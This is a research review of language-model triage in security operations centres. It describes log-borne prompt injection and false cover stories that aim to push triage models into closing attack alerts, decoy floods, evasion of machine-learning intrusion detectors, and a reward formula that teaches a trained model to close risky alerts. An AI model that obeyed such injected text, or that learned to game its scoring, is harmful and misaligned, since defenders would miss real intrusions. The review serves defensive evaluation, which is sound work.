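# Reliability of language-model security monitors against adaptive AI adversaries

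## How security alerts are triaged and what the attacker writes

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. It uses telemetry, the records that computers, networks and applications produce of their activity. Software turns a small part of these records into alerts, and someone has to decide whether to close each one as harmless or escalate it for investigation. This first decision is called alert triage. Junior analysts used to make it, but SOCs increasingly leave it to language models. This is a problem because much of the text in telemetry comes from whoever was using the machine at the time, which during an attack is the attacker.

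### From event to decision

In a simple case, an intruder has stolen an engineer's account. At night the intruder logs in through a browser, types a reason for needing emergency access to a database server, and runs a program there that sends customer records to an address outside the company.

Several systems each record part of this activity. The login gateway logs the browser session. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on the server, which records program behaviour and can block it, logs the start of the program. Network equipment logs the outgoing connection. These logs all go to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects telemetry from many sources, searches it and raises alerts based on rules.

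No single record here proves an attack, since engineers do log in at night when something breaks. Detectors therefore start by producing weaker evidence, called signals. A signature fires when an event matches a known bad pattern, such as a program running from a temporary folder. A behavioural baseline fires when an account does something it has never done before. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates a company of 200 people and combines such signals with a formula. Every account, device and service has a risk *r* between 0 and 1, and a new signal of weight *w* changes it to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). A rule that fires often gets less weight. If the night login and the unfamiliar program each weigh 0.5, the risk of the engineer's account rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, which passes the threshold of 0.7 and raises an alert.

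On a simulated day, 422,509 events produced 4,732 signals and 85 alerts. Only the alerts went to a language model, because of the cost. Each call took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds and cost $0.0008 to $0.009, so making a call for every event would cost this small company roughly $340 to $3,800 a day. The detectors' computation cost about a hundredth of a cent.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes a university SOC where researchers worked as entry-level analysts. A tier-1 analyst claims an alert, reads its addresses and times, looks up the domains in reputation services, writes down the findings, and either closes the alert or passes it to a tier-2 analyst with wider access to internal systems. The researchers timed eight tickets, which took 9 to 18 minutes each by hand. Many alerts are what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*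 (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls benign triggers, in which the rule matched correctly but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. Analysts can recognise these only with local context.

Escalating a harmless alert wastes an analyst's time. Closing an alert that belonged to a real attack, a wrongful closure, may leave the attack undiscovered, because as Tsegai and colleagues point out, a closed alert may get no further review. The attack can still be found if another of its alerts stays open. The stolen account might raise one alert and the database server another, and an analyst who opens either can find the intruder. Canale therefore separately counts erased attacks, which are detected attacks that no analyst sees because triage leaves them with no open alert.

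### Where the language model sits

The most modest use of a language model is to summarise an alert for an analyst, who then decides alone. According to *REFINE* (2026), a paper on triage, Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that analysts mostly used language models this way, for comprehension rather than for triage decisions.

A model can also label alerts. In Canale's set-up, the model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some context, such as the account holder's role, usual hours and on-call status. It returns a verdict (malicious, benign or needs review), a confidence level, and the identifiers of the events it relied on. A model that makes or proposes this decision is a triage model, whether or not it has tools to fetch more evidence.

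A model with tools works more like an analyst. Banstola and colleagues gave a locally hosted model access to the SOC's own search systems. In one case, the model received an alert that an internal machine had contacted an address associated with a known backdoor. It searched the SIEM for the traffic and looked up the domain in VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 scanning engines flagged it. It then traced the connection to an internal address, identified the device and its owner, and drafted a report recommending that the SOC isolate the machine. A human analyst reviews such drafts and makes the final decision.

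Commercial products go further. In March 2025, Microsoft introduced an agent that resolves false alarms among reported phishing emails and escalates only the malicious cases. Microsoft's marketplace listing for the agent's successor also covers identity and cloud alerts, and its documentation describes verdicts reached without step-by-step human input. Google Cloud's comparable agent, described in *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, runs its own searches before judging an alert, and Google Cloud advertises that it helps close alerts automatically. TechInformed reported Google's figure of more than 5 million alerts investigated, which measures adoption but not how many verdicts were right.

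Security software can go beyond closing alerts and respond to them by locking an account or cutting a machine off from the network. Vendors differ on how much of this response to delegate to software. *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (Daws, 2026) describes a preview product that investigates alerts and proposes responses with supporting evidence. *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) describes an agent that contains high-confidence identity threats by itself.

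### Who writes the record

When the alert about the stolen account reaches a triage model, the record behind it has two kinds of content.

| Field | Who writes it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Program path | Intruder | The name and folder the intruder gave the program |
| Command line | Intruder | The program's name and the options typed after it |
| Browser identifier | Intruder | A line of text the browser sends with each request, normally its make and version |
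| Typed justification | Intruder | The reason given for emergency access |
| Time | Sensor | When the program started |
| Process identity | Sensor | The process number and the account it runs under |
| Destination address | Sensor | Where the customer records went |

The first four are attacker-written fields, parts of a log record whose content the attacker chooses. The intruder also has some influence over the other three, because the intruder picks the hour and the destination. But as long as the sensor works, it records the address the intruder actually contacted. The process identity correctly names the engineer's account, but it misleads anyone who assumes that the engineer was at the keyboard.

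An attacker does not need an account to write to the logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists requested web addresses, browser identifiers, domain lookups and attempted usernames among the fields that an outsider can fill. When a login fails, for example, a public server logs whatever the visitor typed as a username. Defenders can't simply stop collecting hostile input, because logging it is the purpose of the system.

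Both kinds of content then reach the model as text in one message. Canale's instructions tell the model to treat every field as untrusted data, but they do not mark which fields the attacker could have written. A sentence in the command line appears a few characters from the destination address, and the model has to judge how much to trust each.

### Six ways to shape telemetry

The intruder can try to leave no record by working where no sensor runs or by deleting logs afterwards. Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries* ranks clearing event logs fifteenth among attack techniques for 2020 to 2024. Deleting logs from the server does not remove copies the SIEM already holds.

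A quieter approach is to imitate the engineer's normal activity by working slowly, with the engineer's usual tools and at the engineer's usual hours. Slowness helps against Canale's risk score, which halves every six hours. If the intruder had waited six hours between the login and the program, the account's risk would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 and then risen only to 0.625, which is too low to raise an alert. A defender can make the score decay more slowly, but this causes many more false alarms.

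Language models give the attacker a third option, prompt injection, which means placing text in the data a model reads so that it acts as an instruction. This can work because the model receives its operator's instructions and the data it is examining through the same channel, with no dependable boundary between them. In the example, the command line might include a sentence telling the model to mark the event as benign. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, call the log version passive prompt injection, because the text stays in storage until somebody queries the model about it. An attacker may also try to make the model stop its analysis instead of returning a false verdict. ESET, a security company, found a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. One of the script's comments, which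 had no effect when the script ran, contained a request for help in building a nuclear weapon. ESET thinks the group hoped an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

A cover story is false but plausible text in an attacker-written field that explains the activity as legitimate. The intruder's typed justification might cite a maintenance ticket, or the program's name might suggest a health check. Canale's simulated attacker succeeded with such stories. They contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands won't detect them, and an honest engineer could have typed the same words. To refute the story, the model needs a record that the intruder did not write, such as the ticket system's list of open tickets.

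An intruder can also flood the queue with decoys to use up the alert budget, the number of false alarms analysts can examine in a day. Karanjai and colleagues list generating false positives as one of four attack objectives, and Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, includes decoy investigations among the outcomes an attacker can cause. Attackers can use the same tactic on a smaller scale against the model itself. ESET mentions a software package whose main file repeated one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the model's input limit before it reached the malicious part.

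The last way is to take over the sensor. Attackers have tools called EDR killers that disable endpoint protection, and an intruder with administrator rights on the database server may be able to stop or falsify the recording. The intruder then controls the bottom half of the table too, at least for that machine. The network equipment still records the connection, which is a good reason to keep sensors on separate systems.

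### Three grades of attacker

How often these attacks work depends heavily on what the attacker knows, and studies make quite different assumptions about this. Attacker knowledge can be divided into three grades.

A fixed attacker uses the same methods whatever the defence. Tests that replay recorded attacks, like the one by Tsegai and colleagues, measure a triage model against this grade of attacker, because a recorded attacker cannot react to the defence.

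An informed attacker knows that a language model will probably read their text and tailors it to the model, without seeing the result. Pandey and Bhujang assume such an attacker, who knows that a model sits somewhere downstream but does not know its prompt and does not revise the text after watching its behaviour. The UAC-0099 script seems to be an example from outside the laboratory.

A retrying attacker sees verdicts, or their effects, and tries again. In Canale's experiment, the attacker was Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model. It proposed a string for an attacker-controlled field, learned only the verdict, and proposed another, up to eight times. Informed and retrying attackers are both adaptive, meaning they change their behaviour in response to what they know or observe of the defence.

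SOCs don't publish their verdicts, so a real intruder may never see one, but could infer it from its effects. If a malicious verdict automatically locks the account, the intruder finds out when the session ends. Automatic containment in Canale's simulation took a median of 8.9 minutes, so an intruder who is still connected after half an hour has some reason to think the model accepted the story. If the defender uses a commercial model that anyone can query, an attacker might also rehearse on a copy, though the prompt and local context would differ. Retrying is risky because most of the failed strings in Canale's test led the model to call the activity malicious, and defenders can also look for a run of odd justifications from one account.

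Retrying used to require a patient, skilled person who could invent a new explanation after each failure and make it fit the victim's systems. A language model can do this in seconds, for many fields and many targets at once. If the attacker pays about as much per call as the defender does for the same small model, eight rounds cost about a cent. Feedback remains scarce for the attacker, and defenders have some control over it.

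### What it would mean to trust the model

The reliability of language-model triage depends on the job the model is trusted to do. A model that ranks alerts can delay the discovery of an attack by placing its alert low in the queue. A model that summarises alerts can mislead an analyst, though the analyst may still check the raw record. A model that closes alerts removes that check. A model that responds to alerts can also lock out the real engineer during an emergency, and its actions give a retrying attacker the feedback just described.

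When a model can close alerts, the first measure to consider is its wrongful closure rate, the share of alerts from real attacks that it closes. The share of detected attacks that it erases can be much lower, because the model must close every alert an attack raises to erase it. Suppose a model wrongly closes 30% of attack alerts and an attack raises three alerts. If the three verdicts were independent, the model would erase 0.3³, or 2.7%, of such attacks. The verdicts are unlikely to be independent when the same false justification appears in all three records, and in the worst case the model would erase 30% of such attacks.

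Neither rate means much without the number of remaining false alarms, because a model that escalates every alert never wrongly closes one but saves no work. Canale measures detection within a budget of ten false positives a day. An evaluation of any triage model should therefore report which of these jobs the model can do within the alert budget, how often it wrongly closes alerts, and whether the attacker is fixed, informed or retrying. A low rate of wrongful closure on recorded attacks is weak evidence about how the model will handle an intruder who can read the result and rewrite the justification.

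## Accuracy of language-model triage when the attacker does not adapt

An attacker who does not try to fool a triage model can still benefit from its ordinary mistakes. Researchers have measured these mistakes on recorded and simulated attacks, and the results vary widely with the test setup.

### Error rates when attacks are rare

Recall is the share of attack alerts that a model escalates, so the wrongful closure rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that the model escalates. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that come from attacks. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is high only when both are high.

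Unlike the other rates, precision depends directly on how common attacks are, which statisticians call the base rate. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed how much this matters. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave 10 records each, so the probability P(I) that a given record belongs to an intrusion is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an alarm A is real:

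P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / (P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I))

Here P(A|I) is the detector's recall and P(A|not I) is its false-positive rate. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If the false-positive rate is one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Recall affects this share much less. At the lower false-positive rate, reducing recall from 100% to 70% only lowers the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

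Axelsson thought that people would start ignoring alarms if even half of them were false. He based this on studies of operators in power stations and factories, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

In a queue where one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, a model that closes every alert is right 99.9% of the time even though it misses every attack. The share of closed alerts that were harmless is therefore almost useless as a measure of safety.

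### Letting the model find its own evidence

Models can triage alerts very accurately when given the right evidence. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave models each alert together with the recorded network traffic behind it. On 100 alerts, half of them from attacks, GPT-5 classified 98% correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%. On a second set of 35 alerts, both models caught 4 of the 5 attacks, but with so few attacks the true recall could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

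Language models don't always classify alerts better than older methods. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared eight language models with conventional classifiers on 178 hand-labelled alerts. A linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that needs little compute, had the highest F1 score. Several language models had high recall, but they rated too many alerts as severe when asked to rank them by priority.

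An analyst normally has to find the evidence, and Tsegai and colleagues built the benchmark ALERT-BENCH to test this part of the job. They replayed four days of recorded telemetry, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. The model receives one alert, chooses what to search for, and decides when it has seen enough. The sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. The researchers organised the reasoning of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in five ways.

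| Method | Procedure | Maximum searches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the previous result | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its verdict | 7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 10 |

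All five methods did badly. Direct-Prompt missed the fewest attack alerts (40.4%) and Chain-of-Verification missed the most (70.2%), although it used more than six times as much text per alert. A newer model might do better, but the researchers tested the methods only on GPT-4.1.

With at least one of the five methods, the model escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%). A SOC could run all five and escalate any alert that at least one of them flagged, but it would then also escalate 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

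### Why the model missed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues looked for the reasons in the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations. The clearest pattern involved searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it retrieved no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. For harmless alerts, retrieving no records changed the closure rate by at most 2.8 percentage points in any method.

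The model tended to close an alert when its query returned nothing, even though it may have searched the wrong machine or too short a period. Because most alerts are harmless, this was usually correct. Across the five methods, investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct closures and 211 wrongful ones, about a third of all wrongful closures.

This is a correlation, and some attack alerts may have less surrounding activity to find. But the comparison between Direct-Prompt and ReAct suggests that the searches also matter. On the 120 attack alerts where both methods found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79. ReAct failed to find any records much more often, which helps explain why it did worse overall.

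Self-review also introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and introduced 132. Self-Refine's new errors were mostly escalations of harmless alerts, while Chain-of-Verification closed many alerts that it had first escalated correctly, so the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the review retrieved no new record. The model was rereading the same evidence with its earlier reasoning still in context, so there was little reason to expect a better answer.

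The third problem was that the model did not investigate harder before closing an alert than before escalating one, although a closure may be final. The average number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five methods had fewer successful searches before closing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation.

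### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to fix these problems. It divides the work among three language-model roles and one piece of ordinary software, which share a running record of the investigation. They can add to this record but not change it. An investigation proceeds as follows:

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
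2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and notes whether it returned records, returned nothing or failed.
3. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
4. The Adversary, a language model that sees the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps.
5. The Judge, also a language model, either decides or orders another round, up to a limit of three. It needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate. To close, it needs either an innocent explanation or a sufficiently complete search.

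In one case, an email account had seven logins within three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist called this an attack. The Adversary objected that the record contained no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, compared with 1.6 cents for the cheapest of the five earlier methods.

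The debate between the roles does not seem to have caught the additional attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, all harmless ones that the Strategist would have escalated, so its overrulings caught no attacks. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50, the same number as the full system, using less than a fifth of the tokens.

The improvement in recall therefore probably comes mostly from the Strategist's instructions. They tell the model to treat closing an alert as the riskier decision, to try other searches when one finds nothing, and to escalate if the alert itself shows traces of an attack tool. This is encouraging for a SOC that can't afford the full system, because the instructions are easy to copy. The Adversary and Judge instead reduced false alarms, from five to one among the 246 harmless alerts in the smaller test.

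The choice of model matters at least as much as the design. With the same instructions and roles, the open model Qwen3.5 9B caught 93% of the attack alerts in the smaller test, while Llama 3.1 8B caught 9%.

### Applying AIDA's rates to an ordinary queue

In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of alerts come from an attack. The share in real queues is far smaller, so AIDA's precision of 94.8% would not carry over to them. Its recall and false-positive rate might carry over, and together they can be used to estimate the precision analysts would see.

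AIDA escalated 218 attack alerts. With a precision of 94.8%, it must have escalated 230 alerts in total, 12 of them false alarms. Its false-positive rate was therefore 12 out of 1,022, or 1.17%. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 come from attacks.

| | From attacks | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Escalated | 9.7 | 117 | 127 |
| Closed | 0.3 | 9,873 | 9,873 |

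About 10 of the roughly 127 escalations would now be true alerts, so precision is below 8%. AIDA would still have spared the analysts almost 9,900 alerts, but at the 9 to 18 minutes per ticket that Banstola and colleagues measured, the remaining 127 would take 19 to 38 hours. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 false alarms in the data. Those data would fit a false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2%, or roughly 70 to 200 false alarms.

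Direct-Prompt looks better in this queue than it did in the benchmark. Its published scores imply a single false positive among the benchmark's 1,022 harmless alerts. In this queue, it would escalate about 6 of the 10 attack alerts and, at that false-positive rate, raise only about 10 false alarms. AIDA would catch roughly four more attack alerts but raise more than 100 additional false alarms. A SOC with a small alert budget might reasonably find it hard to choose between them, although one false positive is very little evidence for estimating a rate.

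A more serious reason to doubt the recall figures is that two rules that fire on web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, as the attacker scanned for hidden pages and weaknesses in WordPress. Neither rule fired on harmless activity in this sample. A filter that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed everything else would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Such a filter would fail wherever ordinary visitors also cause web-server errors.

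The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether a model escalates web scans. Only five attack alerts came from anything else, three from scans of network services and two from attempts to gain administrator rights. AIDA missed four of these five. It did better in a second scenario that included password cracking and data theft, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones.

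### Counting erased attacks

Canale's simulation can show how many attacks a model dismisses entirely, which ALERT-BENCH cannot do because it scores each alert separately. The simulated company is modeled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure and has 343 devices and 23 services, which produce 35 kinds of log. The simulator injects 26 types of attack and labels every event that belongs to one. It also generates innocent activity that looks suspicious, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during a real outage.

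The main triage test covered two simulated days. The detectors used the first 12 hours to learn normal behaviour. In the rest of the run, 73 attacks began and the detectors found 39. Canale then passed the alerts to flash-lite and Gemini 4, a more capable Google model. No attacker tried to influence either model.

| Triage | False alarms per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks erased |
|---|---|---|---|
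| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Without search tools, both models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. With search tools, Gemini 4 kept three more attacks but also almost three times as many false alarms. These shares are uncertain because they come from only 39 attacks in one run. The true share of detected attacks that Gemini 4 removes without tools could be anywhere from about 19% to 46%.

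None of the models' answers cited an event that was missing from the alert. A repeated run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, so asking again would not have exposed the errors. Background on people and devices helped. When Canale removed it, the share of all attacks that flash-lite left in the queue fell from 30% to 21%.

A SOC that tracked only how many alerts its model closed would have missed the problem. Flash-lite closed 81 of the 114 alerts in the scored period, which looks like a large saving of work. The share of attack alerts closed can also mislead. In Canale's complete pipeline, which restricts what the model may decide, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack events but erased no attack in the first three test runs, because each attack still had another alert that was not closed.

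Checking a random sample of closed alerts is unlikely to reveal missed attacks, because attacks are rare. If Direct-Prompt handled the queue of 10,000 alerts above, about 4 of its roughly 9,980 closures would be wrong. An analyst who reopened 100 of them at random would have only about a 4% chance of finding one. Staging known attacks and counting how many it closes would reveal the problem much sooner.

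The simulation contains about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, and more than half of the alerts that reached the models were true. This unusual mix of alerts does not directly inflate the share of attacks erased, but it limits how far the results apply to a real SOC.

### Why stated confidence is a poor guide

Requiring the model to be confident before it closed an alert did not prevent the missed attacks in the table. Canale's basic set-up already required a stated confidence of at least 0.7 for a harmless verdict to close an alert.

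A confidence threshold helps most when the model's stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. One common test is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Flash-lite scored 0.25, so its stated confidence was no better by this measure than a constant 50%. Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Stated confidence was also misleading in the AIDA example, where the Strategist gave its mistaken verdict on the email logins a confidence of 0.95.

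Small models that Canale trained for triage did even worse, stating a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example contained that number. A threshold of 0.9 therefore blocked nothing. Canale suggests, but did not test, calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict instead of taking it from the model's text, and calibrating it on separate alerts. Those alerts would also need to contain a realistic share of attacks, since verdicts that are right 90% of the time in one SOC's queue may not be in another's.

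### Training on past alerts

A SOC can use its past alerts and analysts' decisions on them to adapt a model to its own environment. The system in *REFINE* does this by writing a triage guide from 100 past alerts of one kind, without changing the model. It revises the guide repeatedly and accepts only versions that would have caught all the past threats. If no version passes, alerts of that kind go to people.

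The researchers tested the guides on later alerts from a large company's SOC. Recall stayed perfect for three of the four kinds of alert but fell to 0.807 for the fourth, where two other self-revising methods scored 0.49 to 0.58. Even the perfect scores are uncertain, because one kind of alert had only five threats in the later sample and the labels were the analysts' own decisions, so closing a threat that the analysts had missed would count as correct.

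Canale instead changed the model, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model that a company can run on its own hardware. He first used supervised training, in which the model learns from alerts paired with correct answers. He then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each alert, a formula scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. When training covered every type of attack in the test, the model wrongly closed 27% of attack alerts after supervised training and 16% after one run of reinforcement learning, compared with 45% for flash-lite.

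The results reversed when Canale left ten attack types out of the training. After supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts from unseen attack types. He ran reinforcement learning six times from this starting point, with some variations, and every run made the model worse. It then closed 43% to 86% of those alerts, and its wrongful closures for familiar attack types rose from 11% to between 14% and 34%. A second round of supervised training instead cut wrongful closures to 13% for unseen types and 2% for familiar ones.

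The scoring formula may explain this. Leaving aside points for citing evidence, an answer earned the following.

| Verdict | Alert is harmless | Alert is from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | +1 | −1 |
| Needs review | 0 | +0.5 |
| Malicious | −0.5 | +1 |

If an alert has probability *p* of coming from an attack, closing it scores (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, on average, and sending it for review scores 0.5*p*. Closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. For an alert with a 35% chance of being an attack, the model would score 0.30 on average for closing it and 0.175 for asking for review, although few security teams would want such an alert closed. If the model learned this incentive, it would do the most damage on unfamiliar attacks, because it is likely to give them a lower probability of being attacks.

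Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis, and his test of it was inconclusive. He raised the penalty for closing an attack alert from 1 to 5, so that closing would be the better choice only when *p* was below about 0.15. In one pair of runs, wrongful closures of unseen types fell from 57% to 43%, but in another they rose from 68% to 70%.

The method partly cancels a change in the penalty because it rescales the scores within each group of eight answers. If a group contains only closures and requests for review, a closure gets the same rescaled score whatever the penalty. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run had any effect on the model, because in the rest all eight answers scored alike. The finding about unseen attacks also depends heavily on one type of attack, because 56 of the 83 test alerts involved people using emergency access when there was no emergency.

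## How machine-learning intrusion detectors are evaded

A triage model can only judge attacks that a detector has flagged. In Canale's simulated company, the detectors missed 34 of 73 attacks, even though those attacks did not adapt to them. An adaptive attacker can keep changing an attack until the detector no longer flags it, which researchers call evasion. Researchers had studied evasion for about two decades before language models were used to triage alerts, and much of what they learned about testing defences also applies to triage models.

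### Evasion as a search with constraints

A machine-learning detector describes each program, connection or account by a list of numbers, its features. It computes a score *s* from them and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *t*. If an attack *x* would raise an alarm, the attacker looks for a changed version *x′* with

s(x′) < t

where *x′* still achieves the attacker's goal and can exist in a real system.

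For example, the intruder with the engineer's stolen account could wait six hours between logging in and starting the program. The wait would keep the account's risk score below Canale's threshold, and the intruder would still get the customer records out of the company. Never starting the program would lower the score further, but the intruder would get no records.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) divides the constraints on such a search into four kinds.

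| Constraint | Meaning | For the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | The attacker can make the change | The intruder controls the timing and the tools, but not the network equipment's log |
| Preserved function | The attack still works | The records still reach the outside address |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the result finds it normal | A real engineer might have worked this way |
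| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives automatic clean-up | Changing capital letters achieves nothing if the SIEM converts all text to lower case |

An attacker with a full copy of the detector can often calculate which feature changes would lower its score fastest. Without a copy, the attacker has to make a change, look at the result and keep whatever helped. This is much easier if the attacker can see the score and not just the verdict, because they can tell that a change helped even when the detector still raises an alert.

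### Changing the numbers and changing the attack

Researchers can run this search quickly on a table of features, without modifying any real traffic or program. However, the resulting features may not correspond to any traffic or program that could exist.

Suppose a detector records an intruder's transfer as 500 million bytes in 400,000 packets, an average of 1,250 bytes per packet, and would rate an average of 200 bytes as less suspicious. A researcher can change the recorded average to 200, but the row is then inconsistent, because 400,000 packets of 200 bytes total only 80 million bytes. A real intruder would have to send 2.5 million packets to transfer the same data at that average, and the higher packet count might also look suspicious.

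Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. If *φ* is the procedure that turns a real object *z* into features *x*, and *δ* is the change the attacker would like to make to them, then altering the object by a real transformation *T* gives

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where *η* stands for the side effects. The attacker usually cannot calculate *η* in advance, and it can push the score either way.

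They prove that a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features would evade the detector. The attacker also needs a way to produce that change, which is guaranteed if they can set every feature to any permitted value. This is roughly true of images, where each pixel can change independently, but software is much less flexible. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Android detectors that record whether an app contains certain code or permissions. An attacker can add a feature by adding code, but removing one may break the malware.

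These constraints make evasion harder but not impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues used a collection of 170,000 Android apps and added working pieces of harmless apps to malicious ones. They evaded both a leading detector and a version that its designers had hardened against evasion, usually within minutes per app. But their attacker knew everything about the detector.

Published evasion rates often fail to transfer to real systems. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning over six years. Only about 40 concerned malware, and many of those changed only the features given to the detector, not the program itself. Some attacks on real programs also left traces that a simple check could find, such as permissions that the app never used. McFadden and colleagues add that many attacks rely on the detector's confidence scores or training data, which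 real attackers seldom have. A high evasion rate under these conditions may greatly overstate the danger, though a low rate may understate it if the researchers searched poorly for attacks.

### From system calls to provenance graphs

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) popularised the idea of hiding an attack inside normal behaviour. Wagner and Soto studied pH, a detector that monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. During training, pH records which sequences of six consecutive calls occur in normal use. Afterwards, it treats any sequence it has not recorded as a mismatch.

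Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server and confirmed that it caught an existing attack on that server. They then wrote a program to search for a version of the attack that pH would accept. The first search found none, because the attack needed three calls that no normal sequence contained. They replaced the attack with a variant that did similar harm without those calls. The program then found a sequence that pH would accept with no mismatches, in which the attack's eight calls were spread among more than 100 harmless ones.

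The researchers tested one detector and one attack, and they checked the sequence against the recorded database without building a working attack from it. They concluded that the risk was real but its size was unknown. They noticed that widely copied attack code already included a step for escaping a common but weak restriction. Attackers may likewise add a step for evading a detector that many organisations use.

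*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) applied the idea to network traffic. Attackers were already evading signature-based detectors by re-encoding their code so that no two copies looked alike. But the copies still looked unlike normal traffic, so they were caught by PAYL, a detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. Fogla and colleagues encoded and padded an attack so that its byte frequencies matched those of normal traffic, and PAYL no longer detected it. Their attacker needed only 8 to 40 packets to learn the normal pattern, although PAYL had trained on two weeks of traffic. Lowering PAYL's threshold mostly forced the attacker to spread the code over more packets.

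A version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes was only slightly harder to evade. Fogla and colleagues proved that matching the pairs exactly is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. This gave little protection, because an approximate match was enough to get below the detector's threshold. Fogla and colleagues suggested choosing at random which pairs to count, so that an attacker who knew how the detector worked would still not know which pairs to match.

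Sommer and Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), asked why so few organisations used machine-learning intrusion detectors after years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding new attacks, and that normal network traffic varies too much to define easily. Errors also have unusually serious consequences in this field. Even a correct alarm may show only that something is unusual, and an analyst must then determine whether it is harmful, a task called alert triage.

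Later detectors got more context from provenance graphs, which show how programs, files and network connections affected one another, such as which program wrote a file and which program later ran it. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues tested five detectors that learn what normal graphs look like. When they added activity copied from normal programs to more than 100 attack graphs, without changing the attacks themselves, every detector misclassified every graph. They also evaded several detectors working together and showed that the method was feasible in live attacks.

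The detectors had the full history but compressed it into a summary before analyzing it. StreamSpot, for example, replaces every file's name with the type "file", so a password database looks the same as a holiday photo. Enough ordinary activity around the attack could make the summary look normal.

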